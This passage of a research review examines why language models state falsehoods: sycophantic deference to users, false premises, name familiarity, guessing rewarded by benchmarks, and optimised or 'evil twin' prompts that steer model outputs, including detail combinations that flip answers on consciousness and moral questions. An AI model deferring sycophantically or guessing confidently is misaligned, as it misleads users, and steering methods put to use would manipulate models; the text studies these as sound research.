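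Evidence of this kind can justify a false answer. Suppose a question has ten options, and a source is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. The source endorses a given option 90% of the time when that option is correct, and 1.1% of the time when another option is. The endorsement is 81 times as likely if the option is correct, so it should shift the log-odds towards that option by 4.4. A model with log-odds of 5 for its own answer over the endorsed one should keep its answer, but a model with log-odds of 3 should switch. If the source is wrong, the second model will state a falsehood after a reasonable inference. A bare "I believe" from an unknown user deserves much less weight, and a model is sycophantic if it gives the statement more weight than it deserves.

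Models that defer less to users also tend to defer less to better sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. On half of the questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct, so these are not rates of falsehood.

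The gap between the two models may arise because Opus 5 starts out more certain of its answers, rather than because it gives users less weight. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model changes its answer only when the influence of a suggestion exceeds how firmly the model held that answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) similarly reports that suggestions sway models more often when their unaided answer was wrong, though models abandon some correct answers too.

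Shapira and colleagues tested whether deference to users and deference to other sources share a mechanism by setting 1,000 weights to zero in each of two small open models. They chose the weights using only examples of sycophancy. The altered models deferred less to users, even on new questions and phrasings, and did nearly as well as before on general tests. But they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. Training against sycophancy therefore has to avoid making a model ignore good evidence.

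Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, tested which aspects of the user's sentence matter. They ran three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions with and without a false opinion. They copied the output of individual attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If copying a head's output restored the true answer, that head had helped carry the opinion. These heads came earlier in the network than those that retrieved the answer.

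The next experiment replaced the opinion with a description that shared no content words with the wrong answer. Instead of naming hydrogen, the user described "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Eight of the ten most influential early heads in Llama-3.1-8B were the same as before, so those heads were responding to the sentence's meaning. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten were the same, and some of the others appeared to suppress the original answer. Unlike the token and paraphrase attacks, this experiment meets the requirement in Nakkiran's objection that the cue be identified independently of the model's answers.

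Switching off a small set of the early heads in Llama-3.1-8B removed most of the sycophancy but barely changed accuracy on plain questions, which suggests that the model relies little on those heads to answer them correctly. A plain question contains no opinion, so a true answer to it can't depend on one. The opinion is like the 102nd number in the toy problem, which is 0 on every ordinary input but lets an adversary control the answer.

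The effect also occurs outside exam questions. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) used questions based on real online searches, and users' wrong beliefs led all three models tested to give matching wrong answers.

### False premises

A question can also presuppose a falsehood. Someone who asks when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize should be told that she won only two. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, wrote queries about health, science and general knowledge, and varied how strongly the queries assumed a claim. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false assumptions, and were only 2% to 11% more accurate than models that don't reason before answering.

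Replacing a true premise with a false one changes the right answer, so it isn't a permitted change. Stating a false premise more forcefully is a better candidate, since the premise remains false. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that the strength of the wording still affected the reasoning models' answers.

Trusting a question's premise is usually sensible. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods for catching false premises across several model families and benchmarks. Methods that did better on questions with false premises tended to do worse on ordinary ones, because their fact checks also rejected true premises. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions have a false premise, and a checker catches 80% of those but rejects 10% of the true premises. It would correct 40 false premises and wrongly reject 95 true ones.

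Sato (2025), in *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, asked language models how to start building "a scientific prediction method" by fusing the periodic table with tarot divination. A control prompt asked only about the similarities and differences between the two subjects. OpenAI's o3 model scored the replies for hallucination or speculation from 0 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 5.5 on the fused prompt and 3.4 on the control, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8.2 and 3.0.

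Sato concludes that forcing a model to fuse incompatible ideas induces hallucination, but the evidence is weak. Sato tested only one incompatible pair of concepts, and no person checked the scores. Each model's 15 scores on the fused prompt came from three replies, each scored five times. Three replies are too few for a reliable comparison, because GPT-4o's first reply averaged 7.0 and its third averaged 3.0, below its average on the control.

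The scale also counts speculation as hallucination, even though the user asked for speculation. According to o3's assessment, one GPT-4o reply misstated no concrete chemical facts. The study therefore shows that some models go along with a dubious project, which is a weaker finding than that they state falsehoods. In any case, any reader can see that the request is odd.

### Familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma 2, a family of small open models, determines whether it has enough information to answer questions about people, films and other named things. They asked for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found one internal direction that was active almost only on known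 names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. This pattern held for all four kinds of name.

The researchers then changed these directions while the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made the model refuse almost every time. Altering the weights so that the model could no longer use this direction sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player. Changing the directions also affected how much later attention heads attended to the name, which is how the model retrieves facts about it.

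In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of internal directions that favour declining to answer is active by default, and unfamiliar names strengthen it. A familiar name activates other directions that suppress this group. The model therefore declined to guess which sport the unknown Michael Batkin plays, but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated those other directions for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

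This circuit can produce a falsehood without any intervention when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. The known-answer directions were weakly active, and when the researchers substantially suppressed them, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, the model had also declined to name a paper by a less well-known researcher.

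The circuit is only part of the mechanism. Artificially activating the unknown-name directions did not by itself make Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. Both teams had to amplify the directions far beyond their usual strength to get clear effects. Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

Familiarity explains why the model answered the question about Karpathy, but not why it chose that title. A plausible reason is that he and the paper are often mentioned together, since both are prominent in deep learning. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists "knowledge overshadowing" as a cause of hallucination. This happens when a common association displaces a less common fact.

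Unlike a user's opinion, a name is part of the question itself, and there is some evidence that true answers depend on recognizing it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the known-answer directions for Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty. Familiarity is useful because a model usually knows more about names it recognizes. But familiarity mainly affects whether the model answers, so it can't explain how the model knows that Jordan's sport is basketball and not tennis.

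### Rare facts and rewarded guesses

Language models sometimes state falsehoods without any misleading cue. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a model which generates statements can also serve as a judge of them. Give it a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and count a statement as accepted if the model assigns it a probability above a set threshold. For a model without prompts, Kalai and colleagues prove that

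error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where the error rate is how often the model generates a false statement, |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of false ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could predict text better by rescaling its probabilities.

A model that never saw a person's birthday has no reason to favour any of the 365 possible dates. It can't tell the true date from the false ones, so its misclassification rate is 50%. With one valid statement and 364 false ones, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

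The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how often this will happen. If 200 of 1,000 randomly drawn facts appear once, a standard estimate due to Alan Turing gives about a 20% chance that the next fact drawn will be new. The claim that a pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong comes from this estimate. For 100 million training examples, the exact theorem lowers that bound by about two percentage points plus δ. An earlier version, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), didn't cover prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

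A model can also make errors because it can't use a good cue. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't use "She" to predict "her mind" rather than "his mind", because "She" is more than two words back. On an equal mix of such sentences about men and women, it must be wrong at least half the time, even though the cue it needs is readable and robust.

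False statements are still avoidable. Cossio summarizes a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate. The proof constructs a set of correct answers that differs from the model's output on at least one input, however long the model trains. But the proof allows only one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" would normally count as an error. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could look up a fixed set of answers, use a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise say "I don't know". This system would never state a falsehood, though it would be of limited use.

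Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but common tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which could support training models to abstain because guessing is then worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and a guess with a 20% chance of being right loses seven points on average.

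A model could make many of these errors and still base its true answers on robust cues, which limits what one can infer from a high rate of falsehoods.

### Readable cues can be brittle

A cue that people can read may still be non-robust in the formal sense. Suppose users who state an opinion on a two-option question are right 80% of the time. Let the feature f be 1 if the user favours the first option and −1 if the user favours the second. If each option is correct equally often, f needs no rescaling, and its average agreement with the label is

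E[ y · f(x) ] = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

An adversary who can replace every opinion with a wrong one lowers this to −1. The opinion is therefore useful, readable and non-robust.

This assumes that replacing the opinion is a permitted change. The replacement doesn't change the right answer, but it arguably changes the available evidence. If false testimony isn't a permitted change, the same cue becomes robust. Pixel noise doesn't raise this difficulty, because nobody would treat it as testimony about whether a picture shows a dog.

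A spelling mistake is a clearer case. Ferrando and colleagues list "Michael Joordan" among the names that activated the unknown-name direction in Gemma 2. Most readers would still recognize the basketball player, and the extra letter doesn't change the answer to a question about him. The example suggests that a harmless change can disrupt the familiarity cue, but it doesn't show how the model would have answered, and a refusal would not be a falsehood.

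When a harmless change makes a model state a falsehood, the change may have disrupted a cue that people can read. Researchers would have to rule out such cues before concluding that the disrupted cue was hidden.

A faithful paraphrase can't add a user's opinion or a false premise, so neither cue explains why the paraphrase attack SECA works, except where its checker let an unfaithful rewording through. Emphasis, unusual vocabulary and less familiar ways of referring to the same thing could still explain it. Researchers could hold these constant and count how many of the damaging paraphrases still work.

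People can also read a cue without being able to tell how much weight a model gives it. Anyone can see that a question names Andrej Karpathy, but a reader couldn't tell from the question that his name is familiar enough for Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer, or that it would refuse if the name were less familiar. That makes the model hard to predict, but this problem differs from the one in images, where people can't see the pattern at all.

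## Unreadable prompts that carry usable information

Researchers have found strings that look like gibberish to people but still lead language models to right answers, unlike opinions, false premises and familiar names, which anyone can see in a prompt. If such a string also works in models that weren't used to find it, it is less likely to be a quirk of one model, and would suggest that text can contain patterns that models use and people can't read. The evidence comes from searches much like the one Yao and colleagues used to induce falsehoods, but aimed at true answers or at preserving a message.

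### Strings that retrieve facts

The early work used BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks in sentences. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) tested it on 41 kinds of facts, such as people's places of birth. For each kind, they searched for five or seven tokens to put between a name and a blank, so that BERT would fill the blank correctly. The search used up to about 1,000 training facts of each kind and excluded proper nouns and any word that was an answer in those facts.

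On facts outside the training set, BERT gave the right answer 43.3% of the time with these strings, compared with 31.1% with sentences that people had written and 34.1% with the best phrases from an earlier method based on text mining and paraphrasing. The string for the position an athlete plays was "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which is unreadable as a phrase but contains several words from sport.

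Every name in a category shared the same string, so the string couldn't contain facts about any one of them. It could only indicate which kind of fact to supply and make some answers more likely. Making some answers more likely can raise accuracy even when the model retrieves no knowledge. For example, "French" was the correct answer for 60% of the names in the native language category, so a string that made BERT answer "French" for everyone would be right 60% of the time.

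Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how much this mattered. They trained a simple word-counting classifier and two partly or wholly scrambled versions of BERT on the training facts. They classed a test fact as easy if any of these models predicted it, and hard otherwise.

| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences written by people | 41.5% | 24.3% |
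| AutoPrompt strings | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Freely adjustable vectors | 75.6% | 33.0% |

If we weight the two groups by size, about five-sixths of the strings' advantage over human sentences comes from the easy facts. Given one string for the positions people held, which included "voting municipal" and "consecrated", BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. *AutoPrompt* acknowledges that its prompts often just make the most common answer more likely. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) similarly concludes that the best prompts were those that, on their own, made a model favour the answers most common in the test.

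This doesn't account for all of the improvement. BERT may have known some of the facts it could also guess. The last row of the table comes from prompts made of vectors that need not correspond to any token, and these also did clearly better on facts that were hard to guess. A search can therefore find inputs that draw more facts out of a model than an ordinary sentence does, but the readable-token version gained only 2.4 points on the hard-to-guess facts.

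In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) repeated the AutoPrompt search on 15 models and tried each model's strings on the others to see whether they worked there too.

| Model answering | Sentences written by people | Strings found on BERT-base | Strings found on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.8% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
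| BERT-large | 35.8% | 47.0% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6% | 37.8% | 44.1% |
| T5-large | 28.2% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 17.0% | 18.3% | 15.4% |

The strings were less accurate in most other models, but those found on BERT-base still beat the human sentences in 12 of the other 14. This transfer doesn't rule out guessing, because the same answers are common whichever model fills in the blanks. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would score 26.9%, about the same as the BERT-base strings averaged across all 15 models.

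Rakotonirina and colleagues also let one model propose tokens and another choose among them. The best such pair raised the average to 29.5%, while the worst lowered it to 16.0%. Across the six sets of strings they analysed, the sets closer in meaning to the human sentences were more accurate on the model that proposed the tokens, with a correlation above 0.9. Six sets is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that the most effective strings were also the least opaque.

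### Evil twins

An AutoPrompt string has to work for hundreds of names at once. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for a garbled version of a single prompt. They had Vicuna-7B write 100 replies to an ordinary request, then looked for a string that made those replies as likely as possible. The result, which they call an evil twin, is unreadable but has nearly the same effect as the original prompt.

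They measured the difference between an original prompt p* and a twin p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p*, p) = E[ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ],

where d is a reply and E is the average over replies that the model writes to p*. The distance is zero only if the two prompts make every reply equally likely. For "Describe the star formation process", the twin had a distance of 4.4. GPT-4 had seen the same 100 replies and guessed that the prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a distance of 16.3. With natural logarithms, a typical reply was about 80 times less likely with the twin than with the original, and about 12 million times less likely with GPT-4's question. The second ratio sounds enormous, but over a reply of 100 tokens it amounts to making each token about 15% less likely.

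GPT-4 had to guess the original prompt without seeing it, so its guess was not a paraphrase. When the original was "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which leaves out the number. The measure also penalises any change in how a reply is worded, even if the content stays the same. The results therefore don't show that gibberish conveys a request better than English does.

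The twins are also less opaque than they look. The most effective searches started from GPT-4's guess, so readable words could survive. The twin of the soil request was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". It contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two", so a reader who knew that could recover almost the whole request. Melamed and colleagues also banned tokens that don't occur in ordinary English text, which make up nearly half of Vicuna's vocabulary, and the twins worked about as well. Foreign fragments and odd symbols therefore seem convenient for the search but not necessary.

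Melamed and colleagues then gave 100 of the twins to other models, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply answered the original request. Vicuna-7B got the top score on 71 of them, Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. The other models all got it on more than half. A string that exploited quirks of Vicuna-7B should have worked best on that model, so Gemini Pro's score suggests that much of what transferred was ordinary content such as "aerate soil". Testing this would require measuring how often a plain list of the twin's recognisable words gets the top score, which the comparison doesn't include.

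A prompt's readability does not determine whether it transfers to other models or benchmarks. The irrelevant instructions that Batorski and colleagues found are mostly ordinary English, yet their transfer tests suggest that the effects depend on the model and benchmark. Still, a single instruction could work for several tasks on the same model. On Qwen3.5-27B, one shared instruction averaged 73.3% across all seven tests, as high as instructions found for each test separately.

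### Which tokens matter

The unreadable tokens in an evil twin contribute to its effect. Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time with a marker for an unknown token, and this usually disrupted the twins more than it disrupted the original prompts. If the readable fragments accounted for most of a twin's effect, replacing the other tokens should have made little difference.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) replied to that paper in *Evil twins are not that evil*, looking more closely at what individual tokens do. Their main data were 208 ten-token strings that each made Pythia-6.9B, an open model, write a particular sentence exactly. They deleted tokens, swapped each remaining token for each of 10,000 common ones, and shuffled the order.

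The final token mattered most. It could almost never be deleted or replaced, and it usually led naturally into the sentence that followed. For example, one string contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues".

About a fifth of the tokens could be removed without effect. They appear to be left over because the search requires a fixed number of tokens. Some of the rest were keywords with only a few possible substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others were fillers, which could be replaced by many unrelated tokens but not removed.

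These results are compatible with the fragility Melamed and colleagues found. About three-quarters of the remaining tokens had at least one harmless substitute, but half had 15 or fewer among the 10,000 candidates, so a random replacement would usually break the string. Order also mattered, since shuffling the tokens destroyed the effect even when the last one stayed in place.

Some substitutions changed the output in sensible ways. In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the end of the sentence from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada, which would not happen if the string worked as an arbitrary password.

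The four researchers also labelled the tokens that looked important to them. Those tokens had a median of 2 harmless substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so people can partly tell which tokens matter. But the researchers labelled the tokens after seeing the sentence each string produced. Recognising a relevant word afterwards is much easier than predicting the output from the string, which nobody tried in this study.

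The results were similar for ordinary text. The researchers could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in natural passages without changing what the model wrote next, and the last token was again the most important. Pythia seems to rely on a few words and a local transition in both cases. This is relevant to truthfulness because it suggests that a model can ignore much of the grammar that people think matters, while still relying on words that people can see.

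### Optimised versions of facts and sums

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about such strings. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, they argue that text that looks incomprehensible to people can contain "latent features" that many models use. They mean information that survives in the string, which is not enough to make it a non-robust feature of ordinary prompts.

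Their search begins with a natural sentence S, shuffles its words and inserts exclamation marks. It then swaps tokens to find the string x that maximises

Σ log P_M(S | x, t),

summed over models M and tasks t. The tasks ask a model to recover the original sentence, for example by translating the string into natural language. The search used two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The sentence "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative" became a long string of symbols and word fragments in several languages.

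To test whether the meaning survived, Duan and colleagues gave models the strings together with questions in plain English. One set had 100 short texts about invented companies and people, so no model could already know the answers. The other had 100 fairly easy word problems from the public GSM8K set. As a baseline, they used the search's starting point, the original words in random order among exclamation marks.

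| Test | Models | Natural text | Shuffled words | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Used in the search | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Invented facts | Not used | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic | Used in the search | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Arithmetic | Not used | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

*Average share of correct answers, over two models used in the search and five others.*

The five other models included GPT-4o, which scored 0.88 on the optimised facts and 0.53 on the optimised arithmetic. Optimisation recovered about 59% of the score these models had lost through shuffling on facts, and 44% on arithmetic. The strings must therefore contain something beyond a random list of the original words, and it isn't specific to the two models that the search used.

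People may be able to read what the search adds, though. The EcoGardens string contains the company's name, "sust" and "able" close together, "nouvelles packstoff launched" and, a little later, "initiative". Someone who knows a little French and German could recognize "nouvelles" as "new" and "packstoff" as "packaging material", and work out most of the sentence. They would find it easier than a random shuffle because related words are close together.

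The questions also help. One asks which company launched a new sustainable packaging initiative, and so repeats nearly everything in the sentence except the name. A model only has to find something in the string that looks like a company. Duan and colleagues found that as a model processed the question, especially the words related to the content, its internal representation of the string became more like that of the natural text. They conclude that models use context to interpret the strings.

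The arithmetic problems are a better test because the answer isn't in the text. In one problem, Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms, which makes 7 × 5 + 14 = 49 arms. The optimised version of this problem contains all three numbers, but not in a clear sentence. Someone who knew only to multiply two of the numbers and add the third could get 49, 77 or 103, and could choose between them by remembering that starfish usually have five arms. That may be why even shuffled problems were sometimes solvable. Some models may also have recognised problems from a public test, although they would have had the same chance to recognise the shuffled versions.

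Duan and colleagues added another baseline to show that keywords alone can't explain the arithmetic scores. They kept only the tokens that most influenced a model's output, and in some versions they added random tokens. With 70% of the tokens kept, Llama-3-70B solved 24% of the problems, compared with 75% for the optimised strings. But this baseline deletes information needed to solve the problems. In the printed example, the 70% version of the starfish problem is missing the number 14, so nobody could solve it reliably. A fairer baseline would keep every number and content word, in roughly the original order, and surround them with noise.

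The researchers' explanation centres on keywords. Deleting a token from an optimised string generally changed the model's final internal state more if the token also appeared in the natural text. They conclude that models filter out the noise, pick out the relevant words and infer how they fit together. When they barred the search from using the original words, the results were much worse, though they don't give the scores. If strings without any of those words still scored well above chance, that would be better evidence of a code that people can't read.

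*How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) describes translation instructions so full of errors that people can't read them, such as "Reaajaky fgo trormm". Models still often produced valid translations, but the names of the two languages and the sentence to translate remained intact, and those are enough to guess the task. A right answer to a partly unreadable prompt therefore doesn't show that the unreadable part contributed anything.

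Duan and colleagues judged the optimised strings to be incomprehensible without testing whether people could decipher them. A simple experiment could settle this by giving people the strings and the same questions, with plenty of time and a dictionary. If they scored close to 0.80 on the invented facts, the strings would be decipherable with effort.

### Training on optimised instructions

Duan and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn from the strings, using LIMA, a collection of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers. They used GPT-4 to shorten the instructions, because many were too long for the search, and then replaced each one with an optimised string. They left the answers in ordinary English and fine-tuned three pretrained models on the resulting pairs.

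They compared these models with versions trained on the shortened natural instructions. GPT-4o judged which of the two gave the better reply to new requests, with an adjustment for length. The models trained on optimised strings won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of the comparisons, an average of 49.7%, where 50% would mean equal quality. (Another passage in the paper gives the average as 48.8%.)

The near-equal results would mean little if the instructions hardly mattered. A pretrained model already knows a lot about language and the world, so 1,000 good answers may teach it how to reply even without instructions. Duan and colleagues checked this by training more versions with random tokens or nothing in place of the instructions. These versions did much worse in the head-to-head comparisons, but their results on standard tests were more mixed.

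| Model and type of question | Natural | Optimised | Random | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, multiple choice | 54.5% | 55.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, free answer | 58.3% | 55.4% | 44.5% | 46.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, multiple choice | 60.7% | 62.3% | 58.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, free answer | 61.6% | 60.3% | 48.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, multiple choice | 72.1% | 70.7% | 63.5% | 61.1% |
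| Llama-3-70B, free answer | 80.9% | 79.9% | 63.1% | 66.2% |

Llama-3-8B had its best multiple-choice average after training on empty instructions, so its success on those questions after training on optimised strings is no evidence that the model learned anything from them. The differences are clearer in its free answers. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it scored 59.1% after training on natural instructions, 55.8% on optimised ones and about 45% on random or empty ones. Llama-3-70B benefited most clearly from the optimised strings, which beat both random and empty instructions on both types of question. But for Gemma-2-9B's free answers, optimised strings were only about one point better than no instructions.

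At least some of the models therefore learned something from the strings that they did not learn from the answers alone. The experiment doesn't show whether optimisation was responsible, because it lacks the shuffled-word baseline that Duan and colleagues used in their question-answering test. A shuffled instruction keeps most of its keywords, so a model could learn to connect those with a suitable answer. If training on shuffled instructions also gave near-equality, keywords would explain the result, rather than anything the search had found.

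Another experiment shows that the strings have regularities of their own. Duan and colleagues trained four models on natural or optimised versions of arithmetic problems, then tested them on new optimised problems. Training on optimised problems gave an average accuracy of 31.8%, compared with 20.6% for natural ones, so training on some strings made models better at using others. However, they say that training on optimised problems did not match training on natural ones in general, perhaps because the problems were too long for the search to convert well.

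### Correct answers and wrong labels

The title of *Unnatural Languages* echoes that of Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 paper, and both papers describe training models on inputs altered by a search. But the labels in the 2019 relabelling experiment were wrong, so the new classifier could learn to recognise real dogs only from the faint noise.

Duan and colleagues kept the correct answers, so a garbled request for two ways to aerate soil would still come with advice about aerating soil. A model could learn the right connection from the word "soil", whether or not the rest of the string held a pattern that people can't read. We would expect training to succeed in either case. The number sequences used in subliminal learning are a stricter test in this respect, because they have no visible connection with the trait that the student model picks up.

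A relabelling experiment on true and false statements would be a closer counterpart, but nobody appears to have published one. The readable words would point a new model to the wrong verdict, so anything useful it learned about unaltered statements would have to come from the alterations.

Models can also use inputs that differ from the ones they normally use. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) compared natural prompts with their evil twins in 17 open models and one they trained themselves. In the two models whose training text they could examine, the twins used rarer tokens than the natural prompts. Small classifiers could also use a few of a model's activations to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, even though the prompts produced similar outputs.

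Ordinary questions are unlikely to contain the patterns that make these unreadable prompts distinctive. For example, deleting "Argaacter" from the unreadable twin of a question about soil may change a model's reply, but no one asking about soil would write that string.

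## Irrelevant details that add up to a changed answer

Ordinary prompts don't contain strings like "Argaacter", but they do contain many details that are irrelevant to the answer, such as a typing error or a remark about the weather. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) measured how much such details change a model's answer, both separately and in combination. A single detail usually had a weak effect, but a combination of many details, chosen because they pushed the same way, often reversed the answer.

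### Prompts with interchangeable parts

Each prompt comes from a template with several slots followed by a fixed question. Each slot has its own set of possible fillings.

| Kind of detail | Slots | Fillings per slot |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in a list | 10 | 200 |
| Wording of the sentences in a story | 20 | 10 |
| Typing errors in the same story | 20 | 6 |
| Fields in a record attached to the request | 12 | 6 |

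The story describes a woman's quiet walk through the woods. In one slot, "A gentle breeze stirred the leaves" can become "A mild zephyr set the leaves into motion". The attached record holds the kind of data that software adds to a request, such as a time, a region and a priority number.

The model then answers one of three questions: whether it prefers the number 5 or 7, whether causing one harm to prevent five greater ones is right, or whether it is conscious. None has an agreed factual answer, so a changed answer here is not an induced falsehood. But the question never changes, which avoids the main difficulty with paraphrase attacks such as SECA.

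Boix-Adsera and Tessler call each choice of filling a "cue". "Detail" is a safer word, because a filling doesn't have to predict any right answer.

### Adding up the effects

For each combination of details and question, the researchers filled the slots at random 12,000 times and recorded the log-odds that a model gave to the two possible answers. They did this for 16 open models that answered without reasoning first. They then fitted an additive model,

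log-odds ≈ β₀ + Σ β_i(s_i),

where s_i is the filling in slot i, β_i(s_i) is the estimated effect of that filling, and β₀ is a baseline. The formula assumes that a detail has the same effect whatever the other slots contain. There are 10²⁰ ways to word the story, and the formula predicts the answer to all of them from 200 estimated effects and the baseline.

The additive model explained a median of about 75% of the variance in log-odds on held-out prompts, across models and settings. The figure was between 54% and 93% in nine out of ten cases, and tended to be lower for typing errors.

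A smaller test used only two possible animals for each of ten slots, so all 1,024 possible prompts could be run. The separate effects of the animals explained 87.3% of the variance for Qwen2.5-7B, and adding interactions between pairs of animals raised this to 96.8%. Rewording the sentence around an animal list changed the baseline but barely changed the effects of the animals.

Additivity makes it easy to search for extreme prompts. SECA has to try its rewordings one after another, whereas the additive model lets one pick the filling with the largest estimated effect in every slot. Boix-Adsera and Tessler ran the 100 prompts with the highest predicted log-odds and the 100 with the lowest, and kept the most extreme prompt from each group. The gap between the two averaged about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts.

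A gap that large can arise even if each detail has only a small effect. Suppose each of 20 sentences has two wordings, one that raises the log-odds by 0.5 and one that lowers them by 0.5. If the wordings are chosen at random, the effects mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2. Choosing the higher wording every time gives +10 and choosing the lower one gives −10, a gap of about nine standard deviations. The hundred weak cues in the toy problem added up in the same way.

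The measured effects were usually spread out like this. When rewording the story moved Gemma-2-9B from denying that it was conscious to affirming it, the effect was spread about as evenly as if 17.6 of the 20 sentences had contributed equally. The main exception was the attached record when the question was about 5 and 7. Its priority field could outweigh everything else, and a priority of 5 favoured the answer 5, which is a hint anyone can recognise, much like "Barry" in the altered question about Apple.

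### How far the answers moved

A version of the story with only six sentences was enough to control the answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With the original wording, the model gave "yes" a 6.0% probability on the moral question. One set of paraphrases raised this to 99.93%, and another lowered it to 0.000024%. These probabilities correspond to log-odds of −2.8, 7.3 and −15.2.

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, so the log-odds of the answer can't be read directly from the prompt. For these models, the researchers sampled answers to random prompts and fitted a similar additive formula to those answers. They then tested each chosen prompt with 100 new replies.

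| Model | Details varied | Answer counted | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Animals | Says it is conscious | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Animals | Prefers 5 to 7 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Typing errors | Approves of the harm | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Themes of an essay collection | Disapproves of the harm | 0.08 | 0.76 |

These results show that reasoning doesn't remove the effect, but not how common the effect is in such models. To save money, Boix-Adsera and Tessler first checked how closed models answered with random details, then concentrated on cases where the answers were mixed. A model that nearly always gives the same answer may shift a long way in log-odds without ever giving the other one.

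### What the same push would do to a fact

The effect of a shift in log-odds depends on the answer's starting probability. A shift of 4 moves an answer from 50% to 98%, but it lowers an answer at 99.99% only to 99.5%. The table also includes a shift of 10, about the size of the one that took Qwen3-8B from 6.0% to 99.93%.

| Probability of the true answer before | After a shift of 4 against it | After a shift of 10 against it |
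|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 14% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 64% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 4% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 31% |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 98% |

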